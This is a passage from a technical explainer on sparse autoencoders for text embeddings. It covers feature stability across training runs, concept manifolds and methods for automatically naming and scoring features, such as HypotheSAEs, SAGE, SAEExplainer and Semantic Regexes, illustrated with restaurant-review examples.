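Many features not shared between runs were poor, but some had accurate names. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 when a language model used it to distinguish texts that activated the feature from texts that didn't. The feature paired with it in the other run was almost unrelated, so a single run can miss concepts that another run on the same data would find.

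These percentages don't transfer directly to restaurant reviews. Overlap between seeds fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the dictionary size or k, so a dictionary of 1,024 features may be more stable. But the TopK SAEs they tested, the kind HypotheSAEs uses, were less stable than SAEs with a sparsity penalty.

The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million token activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, while reconstruction came close to the reference with much less data. Movva and colleagues stop training when reconstruction stops improving, but this does not guarantee that retraining would produce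 the same features. Scores for how well a language model could describe the features did not rise consistently with more data, so a good name is not evidence that a feature is repeatable.

A milder interpretation is that two runs capture the same content but divide it into different features. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the features that change with the seed carry little predictive signal and lie in groups of directions that recur across seeds. One vocabulary might contain "slow service" and "rude staff" where another has "felt ignored by the waiter". Predictions would be almost as accurate, but a manager could reach different conclusions about what to fix depending on which list they read.

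Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, blame part of the instability on the encoder. An encoder estimates all the activations in one step, and the decoder then learns from these imperfect estimates. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For every input x it searches for the non-negative activations z that minimise

    ½‖x − Dz − b‖² + λ × (sum of the activations)

where λ sets how strongly the method favours sparse solutions. It then re-estimates the size of the active features without the penalty, to undo its shrinking effect, and discourages features that fire together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

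Choi and colleagues compared runs with different seeds by the average cosine similarity of matched decoder columns and the average correlation between the activations of matched features. On activations from two vision models and two language models, ConSDL scored 0.84 on the first measure and 0.78 on the second. These scores are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six kinds of SAE, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best competitor on each measure.

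They also generated artificial data from known directions, so they could check whether each method recovered them. A TopK SAE recovered 3,072 directions almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.98, but its average similarity was only 0.18 with 12,288 directions. ConSDL succeeded in all 16 settings they tried. Methods that gave consistent results across seeds also tended to find the true directions, which is a reason to care about consistency on real data, where the true directions are unknown.

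Features can be more repeatable without being better for a vocabulary. An ordinary SAE had one feature for beer bottles, while ConSDL had five, including bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. A regression on such features would select from more near-duplicates. ConSDL also needs more computation for each input, though this matters less for 200,000 reviews than for the 500 million tokens that Choi and colleagues used to train their language SAEs.

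The most favourable evidence comes from text embeddings. Peng and colleagues assume that every embedding is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a large fixed set:

    f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M, with at most K of the z values above zero

Here each a is a direction and each z is the strength of one concept in the text. Under this assumption, plus some conditions on the data, they prove that an SAE too small to hold every atom still recovers the most common ones, and that a larger SAE keeps these and adds rarer ones. They explain the intuition with an analogy to vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day could invent the word "sidewalktree", but would then need another word for "no sidewalk" to describe a tree in a field. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient.

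The theory predicts that features should persist as dictionaries grow, and Peng and colleagues found that many do. In their dictionaries of 4,096 features, 73% of the features for Gemini embeddings and 69% for llama-embed-nemotron-8b had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of finding the main directions in data, the share was at most 15% and usually about 1%.

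These results don't contradict those of Paulo and Belrose, because the experiments changed different things. Peng and colleagues varied the dictionary size and the training texts, not the seed alone, and they had 450 times as many texts as the firm. Both groups found that common features tend to be more repeatable, although Paulo and Belrose also found unshared features that fire often. Training takes minutes, so the firm can measure the problem on its own reviews by repeating the run with several seeds and checking which features return. Keeping only those would give a more stable list, but it would drop some concepts as specific and as sound as the Supreme Court one.

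### Concepts that lie on curves

A yes-or-no concept suits a property like food poisoning, which a review either mentions or doesn't. But dates, temperatures and colours vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B represents such concepts along curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds. For example, the days of the week form a loop. Moving the model's activations along these curves changed its answers smoothly, so the shapes affect how the model works.

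Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on the model's token activations. The SAEs covered each curve in pieces, with overlapping features that each respond to a short stretch, although a small fixed group of features could in principle span the whole curve. No single feature stands for time. Most SAEs had some features that track the last digit of the year, and so fire every ten years, and others that track the decade. Someone who saw only texts from the 1990s might name a last-digit feature "mentions 1997", even though it also fires on 1987 and 2007.

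If text embeddings treat waiting time like this, the firm could get separate features for waits of about ten minutes, forty minutes and two hours. As yes-or-no columns, these features would give the regression no information that forty minutes lies between the other two, and it might keep only one of them. Bhalla and colleagues add that an SAE can divide the same curve in many equally good ways, which would explain part of the disagreement between runs.

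They recommend interpreting groups of features instead. To find the groups, they fitted a statistical model of which features fire together and which exclude each other. The model recovered the groups for temperature and colour, and a previously unknown one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They describe the approach as an unreliable workaround, because many features respond to more than one thing.

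The evidence on embeddings is less discouraging. Peng and colleagues show that small sets of ordinary features can reproduce the curves for dates and colour codes. They argue that a curve can arise merely because certain features tend to be active together, in which case each feature is still meaningful on its own. O'Neill and colleagues plotted feature families from their embedding dictionaries and saw no curved structures. But they built each family from features that share a parent, so they could have missed a curve whose features have no common parent.

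### Comparison with random features

If an SAE finds real concepts, its features should be much more useful than random ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on language-model activations, not on embeddings of whole texts. It compares fully trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stays frozen at random values while the rest is trained. When a classifier had to detect a known concept from the five most useful features, the frozen versions came within 3% to 8% of the trained SAEs. Another version, whose decoder could move only slightly from its random start, preserved the language model's predictions about as well as fully trained SAEs with a sparsity penalty, and sometimes better.

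A regression that selects twenty of 1,024 columns may therefore predict star ratings quite well even if training did little to align those columns with concepts, so good prediction from activations isn't evidence that the features are worth naming. The PCA comparison by Peng and colleagues does use embeddings, but it measures whether features recur, not whether they are useful, and principal components are not random. For the reviews, the equivalent check would be to freeze a random decoder, train the rest of the autoencoder, name the twenty features that the regression selects, and test whether those names predict ratings on new reviews as well as the original names do.

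## Writing a name for each feature

The regression gives the firm twenty features that predict star ratings, but each is still a column of numbers. Movva and colleagues name each feature by asking GPT-4o how the texts that activate it strongly differ from those that activate it weakly, and they keep the best of three answers. The procedure always returns a single description, even for a feature that mixes several unrelated concepts.

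### From twenty reviews to one name

The feature behind the name "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" can serve as an example. Suppose it fires on 5,000 of the 200,000 training reviews. Movva and colleagues rank such reviews by activation, then draw ten at random from the top tenth and ten from the bottom tenth, cutting each one off after 256 words. Three invented reviews from each group might read:

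| From the top tenth | From the bottom tenth |
|---|---|
| "They charged my card twice and wouldn't reverse it." | "The manager apologised for the slow kitchen." |
| "We sent the steak back and still had to pay for it." | "The bill came quickly and we were out by eight." |
| "My gift card had money on it, but they made me pay again." | "They brought the wrong side dish, which was annoying." |

In the prompt, GPT-4o plays a machine learning researcher who wants to know which property of a text makes a certain neuron fire. It has to return exactly one property, in the style of examples such as "uses multiple adjectives to describe colors". The property should be concrete, absent from the negative texts, and as specific as possible while still applying to every positive text. If all the positive texts mention Golden or Labrador retrievers, the right answer is "mentions retriever dogs", not "mentions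 dogs" or "mentions Golden retrievers".

For the billing feature, "complains about the restaurant" is too broad because it also fits the customer with the wrong side dish. "Mentions the bill" also fits the customer who was out by eight. That leaves an argument about money. "Complains about the restaurant" might have been good enough if the comparison group had been random reviews, many of them happy.

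Movva and colleagues tell GPT-4o that the negative texts do not activate the neuron, although these texts activate it weakly. A weakly activating review may well mention a refund in passing, and GPT-4o then has to find a property that excludes that review.

Each attempt uses a new sample of reviews and a temperature of 0.7, a setting that adds some randomness to the model's wording. If several of the ten strong reviews happen to describe a manager coming to the table, GPT-4o may return something about management responding to complaints. To choose among the attempts, GPT-4o-mini reads 100 reviews from the top tenth and 100 from the bottom tenth and judges whether each one fits the candidate name. The candidate's score is its F1, which combines precision and recall:

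    F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here, precision is the share of reviews fitting the name that come from the top tenth, and recall is the share of top-tenth reviews that fit the name. With invented counts, the scores could be:

| Candidate name | Strong reviews that fit | Weak reviews that fit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| disputes over billing or refunds | 75 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
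| management responds to a complaint | 45 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| a double charge on a credit card | 30 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The real billing name also scored 0.79. The credit card name accurately describes some of the reviews on which the feature fires strongly, but it misses most of them. The score excludes reviews on which the feature does not fire at all, so it can't show whether a name also fits those reviews.

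### How the examples set the breadth of a name

GPT-4o has to make the name as specific as the positive texts allow, so the choice of those texts largely determines how broad the name is. This explains the Napoleon case from the Wikipedia articles. If a feature for European leaders fires most strongly on articles about Napoleon, and these make up most of the top tenth of its firings, then "articles about Napoleon" is the correct name under the retriever rule. GPT-4o has no evidence that the feature also fires, a little less strongly, on other leaders. An annotator who uses the name will answer "no" for articles about those leaders.

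Movva and colleagues dealt with this by drawing the strong examples from a wider range of activations for some collections. The weak examples come from the bottom tenth by default. The last column below, calculated from the dictionary settings, shows the most texts an average feature could have in the strong range.

| Collection | Range for the strong examples | Texts in that range, at most |
|---|---|---|
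| Wikipedia, 5 target topics | top 20% | about 200 |
| Wikipedia, 15 target topics | top 20% | about 100 |
| Upworthy headlines | top 20% | about 90 (256 features) or 350 (32 features) |
| Bills in the US Congress | top 50% | about 530 |
| Yelp reviews | top 10% | about 625 |
| Speeches in the US Congress | top 10% | about 90 |

The top tenth reportedly works well for larger collections but gives names that are too narrow for smaller ones. The difference probably has more to do with dictionary size than with the number of available examples alone. The speeches have no more texts in their range than the Wikipedia articles do, but their dictionary has 4,096 features, compared with 32 or 64 for Wikipedia. The features for the speeches are probably narrow already, so their strongest examples look much like the rest.

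How narrow a name can be depends on how the vocabulary will be used, and Movva and colleagues call the choice of activation range a judgement call. For Wikipedia, they chose a range that would make the names roughly as specific as the topics human editors had assigned to the articles. A firm with reviews to analyse has no such list, but it could name each feature twice, once from the top tenth and once from the top half, and see whether the two names differ in a way that matters to it.

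No single range will suit every feature. In the Wikipedia task with five topics, GPT-4o named one feature "is about a New York State Route", which was too narrow for the editors' topic of roads in the northeastern United States. With the same range, it named another "is about a historical battle", which was too broad for the topic of battles since 1800. However, the features themselves may not have matched the topics.

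Earlier work on naming, including that of Bills and colleagues at OpenAI in 2023, contrasted the very strongest texts with random ones. Movva and colleagues tried this and found no significant difference in F1, but the names tended to be narrower, with higher precision and lower recall, because the very strongest texts usually share some detail that a random sample from the top tenth does not. F1 combines precision and recall, so it can give a narrow name and a broad one the same score. For simplicity, the public code uses the strongest and random texts by default, so its default names should be narrower than those in the published experiments.

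### Which parts of the procedure matter

Movva and colleagues also changed one part of the procedure at a time, renamed the top 100 Yelp features, and compared the F1 scores feature by feature.

| Change to the standard procedure | Effect on average F1 |
|---|---|
| One candidate instead of three | −0.04 |
| Five candidates instead of three | +0.01 |
| One sorted list with activation values instead of two groups | −0.06 |
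| Ten example texts instead of twenty | −0.03 |
| Fifty example texts instead of twenty | none |
| Chain of thought (the model reasons step by step first) | −0.03, not significant |
| Temperature of 0 or 1 instead of 0.7 | −0.01, not significant |

The largest loss came from giving GPT-4o exact activation values, which apparently made the task harder than giving it two plain groups. Chain of thought did not help either, and sometimes GPT-4o failed to return a name.

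These effects are much smaller than the variation between attempts. In another test on Yelp, Movva and colleagues generated ten candidate names for each of twenty features. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best candidate and 0.53 for the worst. This spread is the main reason to make several attempts.

Part of the measured gain from extra attempts may be chance. An F1 score based on 200 reviews is uncertain by about 0.03, and the highest of three such scores tends to be too high even if the three names are equally good. Scoring also accounts for most of the cost. Generating three candidates for each of twenty features takes 60 calls to GPT-4o, but scoring them takes 12,000 yes-or-no judgements from GPT-4o-mini. For the congressional speeches, skipping the scores and using the first name reduced the cost from $1.29 to $0.15 and the number of significant hypotheses from 15 to 14 out of 20.

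All of these results come from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now old. Movva and colleagues expected that models trained to reason might benefit from chain of thought, although GPT-4o did not. Fifty examples were no better than twenty, but that could also change with a model that makes better use of long prompts.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on newer namers, but for SAEs trained on the internal activations of language models rather than on text embeddings. The features of these SAEs fire on single tokens. Neuronpedia, a public website, stores descriptions of many of them. Its default descriptions came from GPT-4o-mini, and it also offers descriptions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models from 2025.

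They measured generative accuracy, in which a language model writes ten sentences from the description alone and the score is the share that push the feature above half of its highest recorded activation. Averaged over six layers of three models, with 300 features per layer, the score was 27% for descriptions by GPT-4o-mini, 41% for GPT-5 and 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one layer of Gemma 2 27B, GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini. The gain from replacing GPT-4o with a newer model is probably smaller than the gain from replacing GPT-4o-mini, but replacing only the naming model may still be the firm's cheapest improvement.

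### SAGE: an agent that tests its own names

A namer that sees only a fixed set of examples can't find out whether its guess is right. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, let it run experiments. Their system uses GPT-5 in several roles and works on one token-level feature at a time:

1. GPT-5 reads the ten texts that activate the feature most and proposes several different explanations.
2. For each explanation, it writes a short test text that should make the feature fire if the explanation is right.
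3. The system runs the text through the language model and its SAE, and records the activation.
4. GPT-5 compares the result with the prediction. It accepts the explanation, rejects it, revises it, or keeps it and tries a different test text.
5. When every explanation has been accepted or rejected, or the turns run out, GPT-5 writes the final description from the accepted ones.

If several explanations that don't overlap survive, the final description lists them all. SAGE can therefore handle mixed features, such as the one for mathematical transforms, Kafka and Autobots, which the standard procedure has to give a single name.

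The tests can also rule out names that are too broad. Neuronpedia described one feature of Qwen3-4B as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested sentences with "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't". Another feature fires on code for locking threads. Its Neuronpedia description did not state what the concept excludes, so SAGE tested "He turned the lock on the door", got no activation, and added that ordinary uses of "lock" do not activate the feature.

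Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia descriptions that GPT-5 had also written, so the difference comes from the procedure, not a better model. Averaged over four layers of each of three models, generative accuracy was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia. They also had a language model use each description to predict the feature's activation on each token of new texts. The correlation between predicted and real activations differed much less, at 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia.

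The larger gain is on the measure that most resembles SAGE's own tests. A description that covers one reliable trigger and omits the others will still score well on it, because sentences written from that description will activate the feature. The smaller gain is probably closer to the real improvement in describing everything a feature does. Each layer contributed only ten features, 120 in total, so the figures for single layers are rough. The paper gives the number of starting explanations as four when describing the experiments but ten in a later test of that setting, which makes the procedure harder to reproduce.

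The names would need rewriting for a concept vocabulary. One begins "Terrestrial lexeme/morpheme detector", which describes tokens precisely but is not a question an annotator could answer about a text.

### SAEExplainer: a namer trained on activations

He and colleagues use the same kind of feedback to train the namer. Their namer receives the feature's decoder column instead of example texts. They insert this vector into the namer's activations at a placeholder word in the prompt, scaled to match the activation already there. The namer then completes the prompt with a description.

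Training starts with a warm-up, in which the namer learns to reproduce Neuronpedia's existing descriptions for 10,000 to 40,000 features. Then it learns from its own attempts:

1. For each of 5,000 to 10,000 new features, the namer writes six candidate descriptions.
2. Another language model writes four short texts for each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of the four produces.
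3. The best candidate becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer is normally the strongest candidate that scores at least 15% below it, so it often sounds plausible but works less well.
4. Direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

He and colleagues run steps 1 to 4 twice, starting the second round from the improved namer. For models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, this takes about ten hours on one A100 graphics card, most of it spent generating and scoring the candidates.

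Neuronpedia described a feature of Gemma 2 9B as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but a text written from this description gave an activation of 0. After training, SAEExplainer described the feature as the Dart programming language and its core library. A text written from that description gave an activation of 135.5, above the highest value on record for the feature (80.6).

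The other feature belongs to Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 had named it "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s.'", and again the resulting text scored 0. SAEExplainer named it "titles of films that include the word 'Hates'", and its text scored 12.4, against a recorded maximum of 3.0. He and colleagues call GPT-5's name a hallucination, but "hates" is such a verb, so the name seems correct but far too general. Their test also leaves it unclear whether the films matter, because the text contained three made-up film titles with "Hates" in them and no sentence that used the word outside a title.

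SAEExplainer's average generative accuracy over the six layers was 49%, compared with 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 27% for the default descriptions. Switching to a stronger general model could therefore achieve more than two thirds of the improvement over the default without any training. The measure also favours a namer that learned from activations of generated texts, even though He and colleagues used different prompts for training and testing.

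A small test with people avoids this problem. Three annotators each read 50 descriptions and chose which of two texts would activate the feature. On average, they chose correctly 43.7 times out of 50 with SAEExplainer, 40.7 with Claude, 37.3 with GPT-5 and 31.0 with the default descriptions. Guessing would give 25. The methods rank in the same order, but SAEExplainer leads Claude by only three answers.

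Training on activations seems to make names narrower. When He and colleagues raised the number of candidates per feature from two to ten, generative accuracy rose, but the descriptions became worse at predicting how the feature affects the model's output. They attribute this to a preference for descriptions with high activations, which narrows the descriptions' meaning. But specific names are easier to tell apart. Among the pairs of features with the most different directions, 16% had very similar descriptions on Neuronpedia, compared with 7% with Claude and 4% with SAEExplainer.

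### Semantic Regexes: names in a structured language

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, change the language of the names instead of the way a model finds them. They surveyed thousands of features on Neuronpedia and designed a small notation, modelled on the regular expressions that programmers use to search text. It has three basic elements:

| Element | Matches | Example |
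|---|---|---|
| `[:symbol color:]` | the exact string | "color" |
| `[:lexeme color:]` | all forms of the word | "colors", "coloring" |
| `[:field color:]` | anything in the category | "red", "blue" |

These elements can follow one another, stand as alternatives, be optional, or apply only in a given context. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` describes a feature that fires on a time followed by "p.m.". To get such a name, Boggust and colleagues add a short definition of the notation and a few examples to an ordinary naming prompt. They show GPT-4o-mini the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly and ask for a brief explanation followed by the expression.

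In tests on 100 features per layer of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, the structured names were about as accurate as plain English ones. The statistical test supports this most clearly for generating texts that activate the feature. The support is less consistent for recognising texts known to activate it, and depends on the model and the measure.

The clearer benefits of structured names are brevity and repeatability. The median structured name had 41 characters, against 55 and 139 for two common ways of writing plain names. Boggust and colleagues then named the same features five times from different samples of texts. The structured names were identical 33.6% of the time, and the plain ones 12.2% and 0.0%. Identical wording is a strict standard for plain English, since "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers" may describe the same thing. But duplicates are easier to find automatically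 when both names are `[:symbol Advertisement:]`.

In one study, 24 AI experts read a feature's description, then wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. They did at least as well with structured names as with plain ones on 9 of 12 features. The plain name for a feature that fires on "expected to" included the detail that the phrase indicates anticipation, and one participant wrongly concluded that a sentence without anticipation would not count. Structured names were sometimes too short. `[:field days of the week:]` led people to write just "Monday", which barely activated a feature that responds to weekdays in full sentences.

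### Applying these methods to whole texts

All three teams tested only token-level features. A token-level feature activates at specific tokens, so a namer can see that the word "Hates" is responsible. A feature of a whole-text embedding has a single activation for the entire review, so GPT-4o has to infer what in the review caused it. Comparing texts that activate the feature strongly with texts that activate it weakly therefore matters more for whole-text features than for token-level ones.

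SAGE's test loop carries over most easily. The firm can write a test review, embed it, pass the vector through the SAE's encoder, and read the activation, without running a large language model to read its internal activations. A single sentence about a refund is very different from the reviews the SAE learned from, so it would be better to take a real review, delete or change the sentence about the refund, and compare the two activations. A zero is also harder to interpret, because the TopK step can set a billing feature to zero when other features score higher, even if the review mentions a billing dispute. The firm could check the feature's score before that step to see whether this had happened.

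The training procedure of SAEExplainer fits embeddings less well. The feature's vector has to be inserted into the namer's activations, and He and colleagues have only done this with a namer of the same architecture as the model under study. A decoder column for text-embedding-3-small is a vector of 1,536 numbers in that model's embedding space, and the firm can reach the model only through OpenAI's service. Even the smallest warm-up that He and colleagues report used 5,000 described features, while the Yelp dictionary has only 1,024. The firm could still use the scoring step alone. A language model writes a few reviews for each candidate name, and the firm checks whether they activate the feature. This check favours narrow names, so it would work better alongside F1 than in place of it.

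Semantic Regexes is best suited to features that follow the wording of a text. A few whole-text features do, such as the one for speeches in Congress that Movva and colleagues report as "contains the phrase 'I ask unanimous consent'". Most useful names express an attitude or an event, such as criticising oil companies or planning to return to a restaurant, and the notation has no element for either. The firm could still use a fixed form by allowing only names like "complains about X", "praises X" and "mentions X". With Movva and colleagues' prompt, this only requires changing the example answers.

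## How names misdescribe features, and how the error is measured

Movva and colleagues choose the best of three candidate names, which guards against an unlucky draw of examples but not against a mistake that all three share. Several scores measure how well a name matches its feature, and each detects some kinds of wrong name but misses others.

### Four kinds of wrong name

A name can be too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates both errors with a neuron that fires only on pictures of pets. Of the six animals in the test pictures, the neuron fires on two dogs and a cat. The last column adds the F1 of each candidate name.

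| Name | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

A wrong name can score as high as the right one on recall or precision alone. "Animal" has perfect recall because it covers every picture on which the neuron fires, and "dog" has perfect precision because the neuron fires on every dog.

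A name can also have the right topic but the wrong property. For example, the weaker name for the Yelp billing feature describes management responding to a complaint. Billing disputes often involve a manager, so the topic is close, but the name doesn't mention money, which lowers both its precision and its recall.

The hardest error to find is a name that describes a high-level concept when the feature responds to a surface cue. For example, a feature might fire on exclamation marks. If most customers who use them are delighted, GPT-4o may call the feature "expresses enthusiasm", and the name can have high precision and recall because it matches the feature on nearly all the reviews. The mistake only shows when someone adds exclamation marks to a dull review or removes them from an enthusiastic one. One of the real Yelp names, "uses exclamation marks enthusiastically to convey positive sentiment",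 includes both the cue and the interpretation, so the name doesn't show which one the feature responds to.

### Reasoning features that respond to a few words

Several groups have looked for features that represent reasoning inside language models. They compared step-by-step solutions with ordinary text and chose the features that fire more on the solutions. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features respond to reasoning or to the phrases that accompany it. They used SAEs trained on the internal activations of six open models, and proceeded as follows:

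1. They sampled 1,000 texts with written-out reasoning and 1,000 ordinary web texts, cut them into pieces of 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation on each piece.
2. They ranked features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100.
3. For each of these features they found the tokens that activated it most strongly in the reasoning texts.
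4. They inserted a few of those tokens into the ordinary texts, for instance three single tokens or one sequence of three, and measured how much the activation rose, again using Cohen's d.

If a feature represents reasoning, adding the word "wait" to a web page should hardly affect it. When Ma and colleagues inserted such tokens, between 45% and 90% of the candidate reasoning features responded, depending on the model, layer and dataset. That range includes slight effects (d as low as 0.2), some of which may be due to chance because they counted the strongest effect from any way of inserting the tokens. In their fourteen main configurations, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect (d of at least 0.8).

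A few words could not explain the remaining features, so they needed a different test. Gemini 3 Pro read the texts that activated a feature and guessed what pattern it detects. It then wrote texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and reworded the reasoning texts while keeping their meaning. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it reached half of the highest activation recorded on reasoning texts. A reworded text counted against it if the activation fell below a twentieth of that maximum. Ma and colleagues tested 248 features this way, accepted none as a reasoning feature, and classified 236 as confounds with high confidence. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

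This standard is strict enough that an accurately named feature could fail it. A refund feature, for example, might well lose most of its activation if Gemini rewrote a review without any of the usual words for getting money back. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast, because a model could spread its reasoning over many features. Their result is still strong evidence against names like "reasoning" that are based only on a difference in activation between two sets of texts.

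They also offer a reason why SAEs might favour cues. Write the internal activation for a reasoning text as

    h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and g is everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another, spread at random over k − 1 other directions (k here counts directions, not active features). An SAE with a sparsity penalty of strength λ, in the idealised case they analyse, reduces every activation by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. They prove that the expected energy (the sum of squares) left over from g is at most

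    b² × √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

With a = 1, b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cue survives with an activation of 0.75. If g is spread over 100 directions, its component in each is typically 0.1, well under the cut-off of 0.25, and at most 1.4% of g's energy survives. The SAE keeps little except the cue, even though the cue and the rest of the reasoning were equally large in the original activation. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK, the kind of SAE used in HypotheSAEs. They present the theory as a motivation for their experiments, not a description of how real SAEs train.

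None of this work tested embeddings of whole texts, but the same mechanism could operate there. For example, enthusiasm in a review can take many forms, unlike an exclamation mark.

### What each score measures

Most automatic scoring methods give a language model the name and some texts, then compare its answers with the feature's real activations. The methods differ in which texts they use and what question the model answers.

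| Score | What happens to the name | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with activation | A model predicts each activation from the name, and the score is the correlation with the real ones | Slightly too broad; too narrow, if most texts are strong examples |
| Detection | A model picks out the activating texts from a mixture with random ones | Slightly too broad |
| Fuzzing | A model decides whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that activate the feature | Slightly too broad |
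| Embedding score | A program compares the embedding of the name with the embeddings of the texts | Right topic, wrong property |
| Generation | A model writes texts from the name, and the score depends on how strongly they activate the feature | Too narrow |
| HypotheSAEs F1 | A model judges 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating texts | Anything that happens on texts where the feature is silent |

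Bills and colleagues introduced the correlation score, which they call simulation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes its two versions, one that uses five random excerpts and one that adds the five most strongly activating excerpts. Five random excerpts are too few for a sparse feature. A feature that fires on 2% of excerpts has a 90% chance of firing on none of the five, which leaves nothing to correlate. Adding top excerpts solves that problem but gives high scores to names that fit only the strongest firings, such as "articles about Napoleon".

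A name that is too broad can pass both versions. If a name wrongly fits one excerpt in ten, there is a 59% chance that the five random excerpts include no such error.

Boggust and colleagues explain that detection and generation miss opposite errors. Detection, like recall, penalizes a narrow name for missing activating texts, but a slightly broad name keeps its score because the texts it wrongly fits rarely appear among the random ones. Generation, like precision, penalizes a broad name because the model writes texts that don't activate the feature, while a narrow name produces texts that all do. They compute detection as balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of activating and random texts that the model classifies correctly. They measure generation with clarity, which compares the activations of the generated texts with those of random texts. Using both scores catches names that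 are too broad or too narrow, but not names that overlook a surface cue. If a feature responds to exclamation marks but is named "enthusiastic reviews", the model will put exclamation marks in the reviews it writes, and they will activate the feature.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) include fuzzing and the embedding score alongside detection in *DECODE*. They suggest that a feature with a high detection score and a low fuzzing score has a name that captures the general context but misses a specific token pattern. The firm can't use fuzzing, because whole-text features have no individual tokens to mark. The embedding score needs no judge and would be easy to compute, but a name and a text can have similar embeddings merely because they share a subject. For example, the name "Praises the refund policy" would probably be close to a furious review about a refused refund.

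### Balanced samples and rare features

Detection scores and the F1 in HypotheSAEs are usually computed on samples with as many positive texts as negative ones, although most SAE features fire on only a few per cent of a collection. Suppose a feature fires on 2% of reviews, and its name fits 80% of those and 10% of the rest. The first column of the table below uses 100 reviews that activate the feature and 100 that don't, and the second uses 10,000 reviews in their natural proportions.

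| | Balanced sample | 10,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews on which the feature fires | 100 | 200 |
| ...of which the name fits | 80 | 160 |
| Reviews on which it is silent | 100 | 9,800 |
| ...of which the name fits | 10 | 980 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Correlation between fitting and firing | 0.70 | 0.31 |

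Six out of seven reviews that fit the name don't activate the feature, yet the balanced sample gives the name a high mark. Recall doesn't change, because it concerns only the reviews on which the feature fires. Precision depends on how rare the feature is:

    precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of reviews on which the feature fires, r is the recall, and f is the share of the remaining reviews that the name wrongly fits. With p = 0.02 and r = 0.8, precision reaches 0.8 only if f is about 0.4% or lower. A sample of 100 reviews on which the feature doesn't fire is too small to show that f is this low. On average, a name with f = 0.4% would wrongly fit 0.4 of them and a name with f = 2% would wrongly fit two, but the second name's precision on the whole collection is only 0.45.

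Balanced accuracy is the same in both columns. It depends on r and f but not on p, so changing the proportions of the sample will not reveal the problem.

Movva and colleagues compute F1 only on reviews that activate the feature, 100 strongly and 100 weakly. The test therefore leaves out reviews that don't activate it, which make up at least 97% of the Yelp collection for the average feature.

The name "is a restaurant review" fits all 200 texts, so it has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. That F1 is above the median of 0.53 for the worst of ten candidate names in Movva and colleagues' own test. A name that accurately described every review on which the feature fires would also get 0.67, because its matches among the weak reviews count as errors.

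Their theory sets a higher standard than their test. It defines fidelity as the lower of a name's precision and recall over the whole collection, which would be 0.14 in the example above. They also tried scoring names by how much of the variation in activation the annotations explain across 100 top-activating texts and 100 random ones, a sample that includes texts where the feature is inactive. Choosing among candidate names with this score instead of F1 did not significantly change how well the resulting hypotheses predicted the outcome. This suggests that the choice of score matters little when picking among three candidates. But all three may be about equally broad, so the result is weaker evidence about whether the chosen name also fits many reviews where the feature is inactive.

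The firm can measure directly how well each name fits its feature. GPT-4o-mini already annotates 10,000 held-out reviews for every name, so the firm only has to embed those reviews, run the SAE on them, and compare the feature's activations with the annotations. Poor agreement could also come from the annotator, if GPT-4o-mini marks every angry review as a match, so someone should read a sample of the disagreements before concluding that the name is wrong.

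### Evidence that names are too broad

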